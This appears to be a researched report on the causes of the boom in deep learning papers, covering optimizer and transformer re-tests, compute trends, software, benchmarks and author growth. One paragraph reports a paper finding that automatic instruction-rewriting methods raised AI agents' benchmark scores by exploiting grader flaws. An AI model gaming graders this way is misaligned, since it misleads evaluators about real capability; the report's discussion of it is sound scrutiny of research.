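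Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern among optimizers. They tested fifteen on eight fairly small problems, with up to 75 tuning runs each and four schedules for changing the learning rate (the size of each step) during training. Across 53,760 training runs, no optimizer was best overall, and newer ones did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one.

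Five years later, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, ran a comparable test on language models. The standard choice was AdamW, a variant of Adam, and papers on newer optimizers claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. To measure a speedup, they first fitted a curve for how AdamW's loss falls with D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training:

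L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

If a new optimizer reaches some loss after D_new tokens, the curve gives D_AdamW, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is D_AdamW / D_new.

No alternative optimizer trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Poorly tuned baselines could account for the larger claims. In a widely copied AdamW set-up for small models, changing the learning rate alone nearly doubled the training speed.

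The best alternatives still seem to be real improvements. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weight matrix as a unit. Muon takes the matrix of proposed changes, M = UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with roughly UVᵀ. This removes Σ, which makes the change much stronger in some directions than in others.

Researchers disagree about whether the benefit persists in large models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW in models of up to 72 billion parameters trained at NVIDIA. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the training conditions differed. The prediction assumed about 20 tokens per parameter, while NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter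 model trained on at least six times as many per parameter. NVIDIA also processed very large batches of data at each step, which suits AdamW poorly. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because NVIDIA matched the learning rates with a formula instead of tuning each optimizer from scratch.

Other careful comparisons have found different optimizers to be best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also from 2025, ranks two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, first for models with 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference between that benchmark's results and their own to batch sizes and tuning.

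Which method does better can depend on whether data or training time is limited. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on very small language and image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon did better on images but AdamW did better on language. Muon's updates took more than half of its training time, while AdamW's took less than a tenth. Faster code or larger models could reverse the language result.

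### Changes to the transformer

Researchers have also proposed many changes to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 of these modifications in one codebase. They compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters, keeping the number of parameters or the compute roughly equal where they could. They trained every version on the same web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They ran a separate test on translation.

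Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, and methods whose inventors had worked in the same codebase as Narang and colleagues. The success of that last group suggests that some gains depend on implementation details. Mistakes in reimplementing the methods are a less likely explanation, since six inventors checked the code for their own methods and all found it correct. A bigger weakness is that the study used nearly the same training settings throughout, so some modifications may have failed only because the settings weren't tuned for them.

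Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters, again without individual tuning. They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks and trained the unmodified model three times to see how much the score varies by chance. Because one or two of 19 comparisons will probably look significant by luck alone, they divided the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by 19, which gives about 0.0026.

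Only two modifications passed, and five were significantly worse than the standard model. One that passed, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, but this result is uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of chance variation. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three standard runs also misses the stricter threshold, with p = 0.0053.

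How harmful a modification looks also depends on the measure. One modification in Zhao and colleagues' study raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but cut its benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Benchmarks can also be misleading. *The Resolution Hypothesis*, a November 2026 paper, examined methods that automatically rewrite an AI agent's instructions to raise its scores. It found that adding a single sentence to the instructions reproduced the largest reported gains. The sentence typically exploited a flaw in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format, and the gains disappeared once the flaw was fixed.

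The research may still have been useful despite these re-tests, because successful methods become part of the standard that later proposals must beat. A later modification can therefore fail partly because the model it is compared with already includes earlier improvements. SwiGLU, for instance, was one of the few changes that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests, and by 2026 it was part of the unmodified model that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison.

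### Do more papers bring more breakthroughs?

Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021, using citations across many sciences, that a larger field can produce more papers without making faster progress. In their account, when more papers appear than anyone can read, researchers fall back on well-known work, and it becomes harder for new ideas to get enough attention to replace old ones.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call a similar pattern the "production-progress gap". *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs and of disruption (how far new work displaces older work) have levelled off. AI tools may widen the gap by making papers quicker to write without removing whatever limits progress.

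The evidence is contested. Measures of disruption rely heavily on citations, and citation habits change. According to Castellacci and colleagues, critics of the claim that research productivity is falling argue that the measurements are flawed or that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, but these arguments have also drawn criticism.

Pan's results on deep learning fit the idea that attention is limited, although the frameworks took in more new methods during 2025, which suggests that their capacity was not completely fixed.

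The main counterargument is that a few successes may need many attempts. Suppose the value of each idea is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The expected value of the best of N ideas is then the average value multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This sum is about 4.9 for 72 ideas and about 6.5 for 386. With more than five times as many ideas, the best one would be about a third better, even if the number adopted stayed the same. The gain is larger if exceptional ideas are less rare. For example, if the value of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of ideas, that value would more than double.

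Both calculations assume that the new attempts are as good and as varied as the old ones, and that someone can recognise the best. The re-tests cast doubt on whether people can recognise the best. If the true quality of methods and the errors in measuring it are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average only half of the apparent winner's lead over a typical method is real. More proposals would then bring more false winners as well as more good ideas, unless testing also improved.

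The history of optimizers partly supports the counterargument. In 2020 Schmidt and colleagues concluded that there were "now enough optimizers" and urged researchers to look for structurally new methods instead of small improvements. Muon, which appeared four years later, is structurally different from Adam, and the developers of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 used a version of it.

Mixture of experts is a stronger example. It sends each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in compute. It was one of the few modifications that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests, and it is used in 12 of the 13 large models whose reports Pan read. A count of adopted methods would include it once, just like a minor setting in one framework.

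## Explanations from the technology: results, computing power, data, software and benchmarks

An explanation for the growth in deep learning papers has to account for both its start, somewhere between 2009 and 2014, and the many years of rapid growth that followed. Good results are part of the answer, since deep learning beat the older methods in the 2012 ImageNet contest and researchers tend to take up methods that win. But they don't explain why deep learning started winning when it did. The winning network, AlexNet, had nearly the same architecture as LeNet, a network from 1989, as Koch and Peterson (2024) point out in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research. The main candidates for what changed in between are computing power, data, software and shared tests of performance.

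### Computing power

Neural networks generally improve when they are larger and train on more examples, and both require more computation. A design that was too expensive to train well in 1989 could therefore beat its rivals once computing became cheap. If this explanation is right, the amount of computation used for training should have started to grow faster at about the time deep learning took off.

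Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that its growth rate rose sharply around 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, gives a similar growth rate for today's most advanced language models.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time of training compute | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | all milestone systems | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
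| 2010–2022 | milestone systems of regular scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9 months |
| late 2015–2022 | exceptionally large systems | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17 months |
| since 2020 | frontier language models | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6 months |

The third row begins with AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Around then, companies started to train a few models with roughly 100 times as much compute as other milestone systems. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these models form a separate group, but the main result doesn't depend on that grouping. Across all systems, training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022.

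Training compute equals the money spent on training times the operations each dollar buys, so their logarithmic growth rates (g) add. According to Epoch AI, training costs now rise 3.5-fold a year (g ≈ 1.25), and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023 (g ≈ 0.40). Together, these rates imply that training compute grows slightly more than fivefold a year, with spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth. Before 2010, training compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, so budgets hardly needed to grow.

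The timing also fits the move to GPUs. Researchers described the use of GPUs for large machine learning models in 2005, trained convolutional networks on them by 2006, and by 2009 had trained a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet's 60 million. Koch and Peterson argue that rival types of model could not exploit GPUs and large datasets as fully. Access to GPUs alone can't explain neural networks' advantage, because one of their main rivals, the support vector machine, ran on GPUs in 2008. More likely, neural networks gained more from the extra computing power.

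Computing power is a better explanation for why neural networks started to succeed than for why papers multiplied. The training compute of milestone systems doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year, while machine learning papers on arXiv grew by about 44% a year. Most of the extra compute went into larger training runs, which few groups could afford. The cost of an ordinary paper depends on the price of a fixed amount of computation, and there is little sign that this price started to fall faster. Performance per dollar has recently doubled every 1.7 years (about 20 months), close to the 21-month doubling time of training compute before 2010.

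The estimate of the break is rough because it relies on only 19 systems for the 58 years before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues also selected systems partly by citations and historical importance, and counted only each system's final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

### Steady growth and sudden success

Model size grew at about the same rate before and after 2012. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, by Jaime Sevilla and two colleagues, lists the number of parameters in 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. From 2000 until at least 2016, size doubled about every 18 to 24 months in all the domains they studied. The growth from LeNet to AlexNet fits this pattern. Koch and Peterson put LeNet at 10,000 parameters, so the increase to AlexNet's 60 million was 12.6 doublings over 23 years, or one every 22 months.

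The three researchers suggest that deep learning broke through when its steady improvement took it past the alternatives. Steady trends can produce a sudden switch. Suppose hand-designed systems start with an error rate of 30% that falls by a twentieth each year, while neural networks start at 60% and their error rate falls by a quarter each year. After three years both are at about 25%, and after four the neural networks are at 19% and the hand-designed systems at 24%. A contestant who wants to win would switch from ignoring neural networks to using only them, even though neither trend has changed.

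The ImageNet results are compatible with this account. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates how far AlexNet's 2012 win exceeded the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The lead is three years using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. All three are below the ten years that AI Impacts looks for in a large discontinuity. However, the earlier trend consists of just two contests, too few to tell which scale is right.

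Steady growth in model size is consistent with the break in training compute, because compute also depends on the number of training examples, the number of passes through them and how many times each parameter is used per example. If size doubled every 18 to 24 months (g ≈ 0.35 to 0.46) while compute doubled every 5.7 months (g ≈ 1.46), these other factors must have grown at a combined rate of 1.0 to 1.1 a year. The two findings also concern different kinds of break, since Sevilla and colleagues found a steeper slope in compute after 2010 but no jump in its level.

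The evidence for continuity is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The dataset contains few early systems and favours those that were easy to find or impressively large. Between 2016 and 2018, language models also stopped following the steady trend, and their size began to double every four to eight months. The cause could have been a better architecture, such as the transformer, or the discovery that larger models were worth building.

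If the crossing account is right, the boom could have started without a sudden cause. But the account does not explain how so many researchers could join a new field so quickly.

### Data, software and the cost of one more paper

A researcher with an idea needs data to train on, working code, computing time and a way to show that the result matters. All of these became easier to obtain, and each improvement means the same number of researchers can write more papers.

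Labelled data used to be one of the largest expenses. From 2008, the ImageNet team limited this expense by hiring people to label images on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers have since expressed regret that the platform allowed pay below the minimum wage, but they say an academic team could not have built the dataset otherwise. Other groups could then use over a million labelled images without paying for labels. Labels later became less necessary. In 2013, researchers at Google showed that networks could learn useful patterns by predicting words in ordinary text, which made far larger sources of data usable.

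If data was an important cause, deep learning should have spread first to areas with large collections of images, text or sound. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, found roughly this pattern in computer science papers on arXiv, with deep learning papers concentrated in computer vision and a few machine learning categories and much rarer elsewhere.

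Software reduced the work of turning an idea into an experiment. The formula used in backpropagation changes whenever the network changes. Researchers once derived it by hand and wrote their own code to run it on a GPU. With a framework such as Theano, they describe only the network, and the software derives the formula and produces the GPU code.

| Framework | Developed at | Released | What it made easier |
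|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | University of Montreal | 2007 or 2008 | describing a network as formulas in the Python language |
| Caffe | University of California, Berkeley | 2014 | setting up standard image networks in a configuration file |
| TensorFlow | Google | by 2016 | building networks in Theano's style, with a large company's support |
| PyTorch | Facebook (now Meta) | January 2017 | running a network line by line, which makes errors easier to find |

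*Machine Learning in Python* (2020) dates Theano's first release to 2007, but *A detailed comparative study of open source deep learning frameworks* (2019) says development started in 2008. Theano translated the whole network into fast code before running any of it, which could take several minutes after each change. PyTorch removed this wait. Other programmers built simpler tools on top of Theano, including Keras and Lasagne, which let users assemble a network from ready-made layers.

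Frameworks also made it easier to compare models. According to *A Comparative Measurement Study of Deep Learning as a Service Framework* (2018), most of them offered AlexNet and later image networks such as VGG and ResNet as built-in options. A researcher could train a well-known model for comparison with a few lines of code instead of reconstructing it from a paper.

It is hard to measure how many extra papers this produced. *PyTorch* (2019) estimates the framework's appeal by counting how often arXiv papers mentioned it, as a share of all mentions of major frameworks. That share indicates which framework researchers preferred, but it would rise if they switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch without writing any more papers. The frameworks' popularity could also be a result of the boom, since Google and Facebook had more reason to build such tools once deep learning was succeeding.

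### Could another method have had the same boom?

The statistician David Donoho thinks that these working practices matter more than deep learning itself. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of recent progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines three practices:

1. Researchers share their data.
2. They share code that others can run again exactly.
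3. They compete on public challenges, with a fixed task, a numerical score and a leaderboard.

With shared data, shared code and a challenge that scores results, a researcher can rerun another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Donoho argues that this cycle requires all three. Competitors in the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, had data and a score but could not build on each other's code. In much clinical research, teams publish their methods but cannot share patients' records. When scientists share data and code without a challenge, they have no common score to improve.

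An invented example shows why the practices might be worth more together than separately. Suppose a project takes twelve months: five to collect data, three to write code, two to run experiments and two to work out how to judge the result. Shared data would cut this to seven months, raising output 1.7-fold, and shared code would cut it to nine, raising output 1.3-fold. With both, the project would take four months and output would triple, more than the 2.3-fold increase from multiplying the separate gains. Because each saving makes the others more valuable, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

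*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published psychology research in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced. These results support Donoho's claim that reuse is much harder in some fields, but psychology differs from machine learning in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes faster growth.

Donoho goes further and argues that another method could have taken deep learning's place. In his view, some architectures that are easier to explain and need less computing power could have matched AlexNet's improvement. If someone had entered one in 2012, the money and attention might have gone to methods derived from it instead. Public challenges had driven large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech before deep learning arrived.

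Two pieces of evidence count against the stronger claim. First, researchers in protein structure prediction had held regular challenges since the 1990s, yet performance jumped when teams brought in new ideas from machine learning. Second, rival machine learning methods had access to many of the same datasets and challenges, but Koch and Peterson's estimates for 1993 to 2018 show papers on neural networks surging from 2013 while work on the other main families of methods stayed flat. Shared practices can explain why the whole field moved fast, but not why neural networks pulled so far ahead.

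Donoho could reply that researchers simply followed the first big winner, and that a different winner would have produced the same graph. The publication counts cannot rule this out. But a different winner would also have had to keep improving as people spent more on it, as neural networks did for over a decade.

### Benchmarks: easier entry and a narrower field

A benchmark is a shared task with a dataset and a score. Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had lost confidence in AI by the mid-1980s. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed that speech recognition researchers compete to transcribe recordings they had not seen. The most accurate system would win the funding, and every team would have to share its methods.

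The first contest, in 1987, matched a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly, then decisively the following year, when five more teams took part. Researchers had argued for decades about which approach was better, and they could now settle the question for this task by counting correct words.

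Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let the field absorb newcomers quickly. Anyone who beat the best score had made a recognised contribution, without having to take sides in old disputes about the nature of intelligence or wait years for citations to establish the result. Top scores gradually became more important than new theory for acceptance at major conferences. Companies and government agencies could also see what they were getting for their money.

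In their account, the same incentive narrowed the field. If a paper needs a top score, the safest plan is to start from the current best method and change it slightly. Researchers have less reason to pursue an approach that needs years of work to become competitive, even if it might eventually do better. Qualities other than the final score also receive less attention. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced those plots.

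For about 25 years after the first DARPA benchmark contest, the field remained varied, and decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of popularity. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to limits on data and compute, which kept these methods close in accuracy. Once larger models and datasets reliably improved neural networks, competition on a single score led almost everyone to adopt them. The narrowing therefore required both competitive benchmarks and a method that improved with scale.

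The evidence for this argument comes from interviews, archives and publication counts. It makes a convincing case that benchmarks changed how researchers worked, but it can't show what the field would have discovered without them. Concentrating on neural networks may have been the right decision. When two researchers compared deep learning to alchemy in 2017 because it lacked theory, Yann LeCun replied that researchers shouldn't reject a method that works just because no one can explain it yet.

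Koch and Peterson also overstate the narrowing when they write that neural network design saw essentially no major innovations between 2017 and 2021. SwiGLU, introduced in 2020, held up in independent tests and became standard. But it is a small change, which fits their broader point that researchers mostly refined the leading architecture.

Easy entry also lowers the quality of research. A shared score made it easy both to write another paper and to report progress that was not real, as in the metric learning papers that Musgrave and colleagues re-tested.

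### A method that other fields can use

Deep learning may also have grown because it has so many uses. Economists call a technology general-purpose if many sectors use it, it keeps improving and it leads to further inventions in those sectors. The steam engine and the electric motor are standard examples.

Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning is also "the invention of a method of invention", a phrase from the economist Zvi Griliches, who used it for hybrid corn. Breeders had found a technique for creating many new varieties, each suited to a different place, and the technique was worth far more than any single variety. Lenses similarly improved spectacles but also made microscopes and telescopes possible. Deep learning could change research in the same way wherever scientists need to classify or predict things, such as which molecules might work as drugs.

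A research method that works in many fields can increase the number of papers in all of them. Industrial robots, by contrast, make factories more productive without changing how most scientists work, and software for analysing brain scans transformed one field but has little use outside it.

To test this, Cockburn and colleagues sorted about 96,000 publications from Web of Science into robotics, learning and symbolic systems (programs that follow explicit rules). They estimated that by 2015 nearly two thirds of AI publications were outside computer science. Applied papers on learning had more than doubled in the seven years after 2009 and made up almost half of all AI publications. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because the study counted journal articles and books, while computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. The learning category also includes methods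 other than deep learning.

Klinger and colleagues looked for three signs of a general-purpose technology in about 131,000 computer science papers from arXiv:

- **Rapid growth.** Deep learning's share of the papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards.
- **Spread.** Its share increased in virtually every area of computer science.
- **Impact.** In most areas, deep learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of papers overall.

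Using the first test to explain the growth in papers would be circular, because that rapid growth was part of the reason for calling deep learning a general-purpose technology. The other two tests are more informative. Deep learning's spread across subjects suggests that people found it useful for different problems, though a fashion could spread in the same way. High citation counts are weaker evidence, because papers in a fast-growing field can be cited by more later papers.

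A pre-trained model is a network that someone else has already trained, usually on a large general dataset. A biologist, for example, can take one that recognises everyday objects and continue its training on a few thousand microscope images. The early layers already respond to useful features such as edges and textures, so the biologist needs much less data and compute than they would to train a new network from scratch.

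In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) searched four large open-access publishers for papers that mentioned deep learning or related terms. They used a language model to classify the 6,956 natural science papers that met their criteria. Of these, 4,656 used deep learning, and 1,833 of those (39%) reused a pre-trained model. About 73% of the papers reusing a model adapted it to a different task. The number of papers using deep learning began rising annually in 2012, and the number reusing pre-trained models began rising annually in 2016.

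The 39% is probably somewhat too high for natural science in general, because the search terms included "Pre-Trained Model" and "Hugging Face", a website that hosts such models. The classification may also contain errors, since Synovic and colleagues checked only 20 of the language model's responses by hand while developing its instructions. Even so, the study makes it plausible that reuse brought in many scientists who would not have trained a network from scratch. It can't show how many of them would otherwise have written a similar paper with another method.

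Deep learning research could keep growing for a long time because the method is useful in many disciplines. These disciplines adopt it at different times, so the total number of papers can keep rising after the first adopters slow down.

### Which causes fit the timing?

The dates rule out several causes as the trigger for the boom. Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch all appeared after 2012, and reuse of pre-trained models in the natural sciences took off later still. Benchmarks had existed since 1987, so they alone cannot explain why the boom started 25 years later. GPU training and large labelled datasets both arrived in the second half of the 2000s, about when a trigger should have appeared.

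Most plausibly, GPUs and large datasets first made neural networks good enough to beat other methods, and a prominent benchmark made their success widely visible. Open software then let newcomers take up the methods, and uses in other fields sustained the growth. No source estimates how much each factor contributed, and the factors are hard to separate because they reinforced one another and there is only one history to study.

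The direction of cause and effect between computing power and research seems to have changed. The first successes ran on GPUs, which companies had originally developed for video games, but today's hardware is largely a response to deep learning research. Good results bring companies revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and these make further results possible. Epoch AI reports that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world's total supply. A graph showing compute and research rising together is therefore poor evidence that compute caused the research.

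An outside disruption to the chip supply would be more informative, and the shortage of 2020 to 2022 came close. In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price, according to a survey that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Yet the number of notable models in Stanford HAI's yearly totals rose from 50 in 2020 to 91 in 2022. This suggests that chip prices did not tightly limit research output in the short term, but the evidence is weak because large companies may have secured chips in advance and some of the models were probably under way before prices rose.

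The cycle of results, money and compute also has a limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train frontier language models is growing 5-fold. The share of the new supply that the largest training runs use therefore doubles every year. At those rates, a run that used 1% of the supply would need all of it in less than seven years. Growth in training compute would have to slow well before then unless chip production sped up. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, Epoch AI expects training compute to double every 20 months, as it did historically, or even more slowly.

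## Explanations from people, money and publishing incentives

Cheap computing and shared software made deep learning research easier, but people still had to write the papers. The number of papers in a year depends on how many people write them, how many papers each person appears on, and how many people share each paper:

papers = active authors × authorships per author / authors per paper

An active author is anyone with at least one paper that year, and an authorship is one person's name on one paper. The equation is true by definition, so it can't explain growth, but it narrows down which quantities a cause must have changed. For example, a hiring boom adds authors, while pressure to publish should raise the number of papers each author writes.

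### Where the growth came from

*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives figures for a worked example. In its dataset, the number of AI papers rose from 91 in 2000 to about 16,000 in 2019, and the number of authors from 194 to about 54,000. The average paper had around two authors at the start and around four at the end. The first of these must be at least 194/91 ≈ 2.13, because every author appeared on at least one paper. With that minimum, each author had 1.00 authorships in 2000 and 16,000 × 4 / 54,000 ≈ 1.19 in 2019. The logarithms of the changes add up to the growth in papers:

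| Term | 2000 | 2019 | Logarithmic change | Share of paper growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active authors | 194 | 54,000 | +5.63 | 109% |
| Authorships per author | 1.00 | 1.19 | +0.17 | 3% |
| Authors per paper | 2.13 | 4 | −0.63 | −12% |
| Papers | 91 | 16,000 | +5.17 | 100% |

The number of authors grew even faster than the number of papers, but larger teams offset some of the effect on paper output. The two smaller terms are rough because the team sizes are rounded. The dataset also covers only a small part of AI research from 2000, so its growth rate is a poor estimate of the whole field's growth.

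*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) applies the same idea to all of computer science. Growth in the number of active authors accounts for nearly all the long-run growth in arXiv preprints, conference submissions and formal publications, under two ways of crediting papers to authors. Eight broadly AI-related categories made up 70.5% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. These categories grew faster than computer science overall, and faster growth in the number of authors accounts for 95% of the difference.

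The number of computer science authors was already growing faster than the number of papers before the deep learning boom. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found this pattern in Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publications, where the number of authors rose by 10.6% a year over roughly two decades.

These results count against the technical explanation that free datasets and software, along with cheap GPUs, drove growth mainly by letting each researcher finish more papers. If they had, output per author should have risen strongly in the 2010s, but it barely rose. Researchers may have spent the time they saved on more ambitious papers. The tools may also have mattered mostly because they let more people join the field, since a student who starts from working code can become an author sooner.

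### Larger teams

Four datasets show how team sizes have changed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 AI papers from journals and conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers natural language processing, and *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers arXiv's artificial intelligence category. The fourth dataset is the ACM figures from the study of author growth.

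| Papers | Period | Authors per paper | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM computer science | 1990–2012 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.2% |
| AI journals and conferences | 1990–2021 | 2.1 to 4.2 | 2.3% |
| Natural language processing | 2012–2024 | 3.19 to 4.32 | 2.6% |
| arXiv artificial intelligence category | 2021–2025 | 4.4 to 5.5 | 5.7% |

Single-author papers fell from 31% of AI papers in 1990 to 3% in 2021, so publication counts understate how fast the number of people in the field has grown.

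Paper counts do not necessarily understate the growth in work. Authors per NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, which *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) attributes both to real collaboration and to broader ideas of who counts as an author. If two researchers each write one paper alone and then add each other's names, both have two papers on their CVs, but there are still only two papers in total. In the equation, authorships per author and authors per paper both double, so the changes cancel out.

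*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI conference papers per faculty member more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 a year. The paper calls this publications per author, but professors usually publish with their students, so larger research groups could have raised the figure even if output per author stayed nearly flat.

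### Where the new authors came from

Most of the new authors probably joined because deep learning was succeeding. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers started to climb in 2015, three years after AlexNet's win. A student might take about that long to choose the field, start a research degree and publish, but the delay also fits other causes, such as new funding.

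Some authors moved from other fields. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of AI faculty nearly doubled in a decade, while other areas of computer science changed little and two of them, systems and theory, shrank between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that AI may be drawing people away. But they divide each professor equally among the areas they work in. A systems researcher who also starts publishing in AI would count as half a person in each area, so part of the apparent movement may be people adding a second interest.

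National programmes are another possible source of researchers. In their 2019 study of deep learning on arXiv, Klinger and colleagues also mapped where the research took place and found that China rose in the rankings while several European countries fell. Positions changed a lot at first and then settled, which suggests that it became harder for new centres to establish themselves. Strong centres tended to be in regions that had both related research and related industry. China still had an advantage after they controlled for such factors, and they suggest that access to data and supportive policies might explain it.

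This is indirect evidence about policy, because an unexplained advantage could have many causes. The study also left out multinational companies' papers, which the researchers could not reliably assign to one location. Klinger and colleagues describe national AI strategies as a response to the technology's success, so the strategies more likely sustained the boom than started it.

China is now the largest producer of AI publications, with 17.8% of the 2024 total according to Stanford HAI, compared with 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States. China's share rises to about 29% if papers with no known country are excluded. If those papers are distributed among countries in the same way as the rest, China published roughly 75,000 papers in 2024. Annual output worldwide grew by 156,000 papers between 2013 and 2024, so even if China had published nothing in 2013, it would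 account for only about half of the increase.

China has also increased its share of highly cited papers, contributing to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the US total fell from 64 to 46. At ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, Chinese institutions had about 40% of author affiliations on papers presented as posters and about 30% on the far smaller group selected for talks, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). US institutions had roughly 30% on posters and 40% on talks.

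### What companies' money buys

Companies wrote only a small part of the AI literature directly, although large technology companies can offer salaries and computing budgets that universities struggle to match. In 2024, industry produced 11.5% of AI publications with a known affiliation, while universities produced 68.1% and government institutions 12.4%. If the same share applied to all 258,000 publications, industry would have written about 30,000. Even if companies had published nothing in 2013, those 30,000 would account for only 19% of the growth since then.

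The share is higher on arXiv and when joint papers are included. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* reports that 20% of arXiv's AI papers in 2020 had at least one author at a company.

Companies also affect how much other people publish. Well-paid jobs may attract students to the field, and joint projects give academics access to data and computing power. But companies can reduce the number of papers by hiring academics who then publish less. The OECD essay cites evidence that private investment is drawing researchers out of universities. No source measures the net effect.

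Industry produced 91.6% of notable models in 2025 but only 11.5% of publications in 2024. Its share of influential papers has fallen. Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2021, 19 from 2022 and 6 from 2024.

Companies may have withdrawn from research less than the drop suggests. Stanford HAI puts collaborations between industry and universities in a separate category, and Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024. Papers from 2024 are also still gaining citations, so the ranking may change.

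The number of public papers is a poor measure of research at the companies that build the most capable models. If those companies doubled their research staff and stopped publishing, the count would fall while work on the most advanced systems grew. A surge in university papers could also raise the count without changing what these companies do. Companies now disclose less about their leading models than they used to, which makes it harder to measure how far the paper count departs from their actual research.

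Public papers are still connected to frontier work, particularly in subjects close to language model training. In Pan's study of reinforcement learning methods, companies contributed to most of the papers, a far larger share than they have of AI publications overall. Their share was especially high among papers whose methods were added to a training framework. A forecaster interested in frontier systems would learn more from papers like these than from the total number of AI publications.

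### Rewards for publishing more

Universities and employers often judge researchers by how many papers they have at leading conferences. This encourages researchers to split one project into several papers and to prefer small, safe changes, which benchmarks already encourage. If this pressure had been a main cause of the growth in research, output per author should have risen.

The average number of papers per researcher per year hardly rose over the long run, but this average can stay flat even when some researchers publish more. Suppose 1,000 established researchers each appear on two papers a year. If they later each appear on three, and 1,000 newcomers each appear on one, the average is still two, although the established researchers have increased their output by half.

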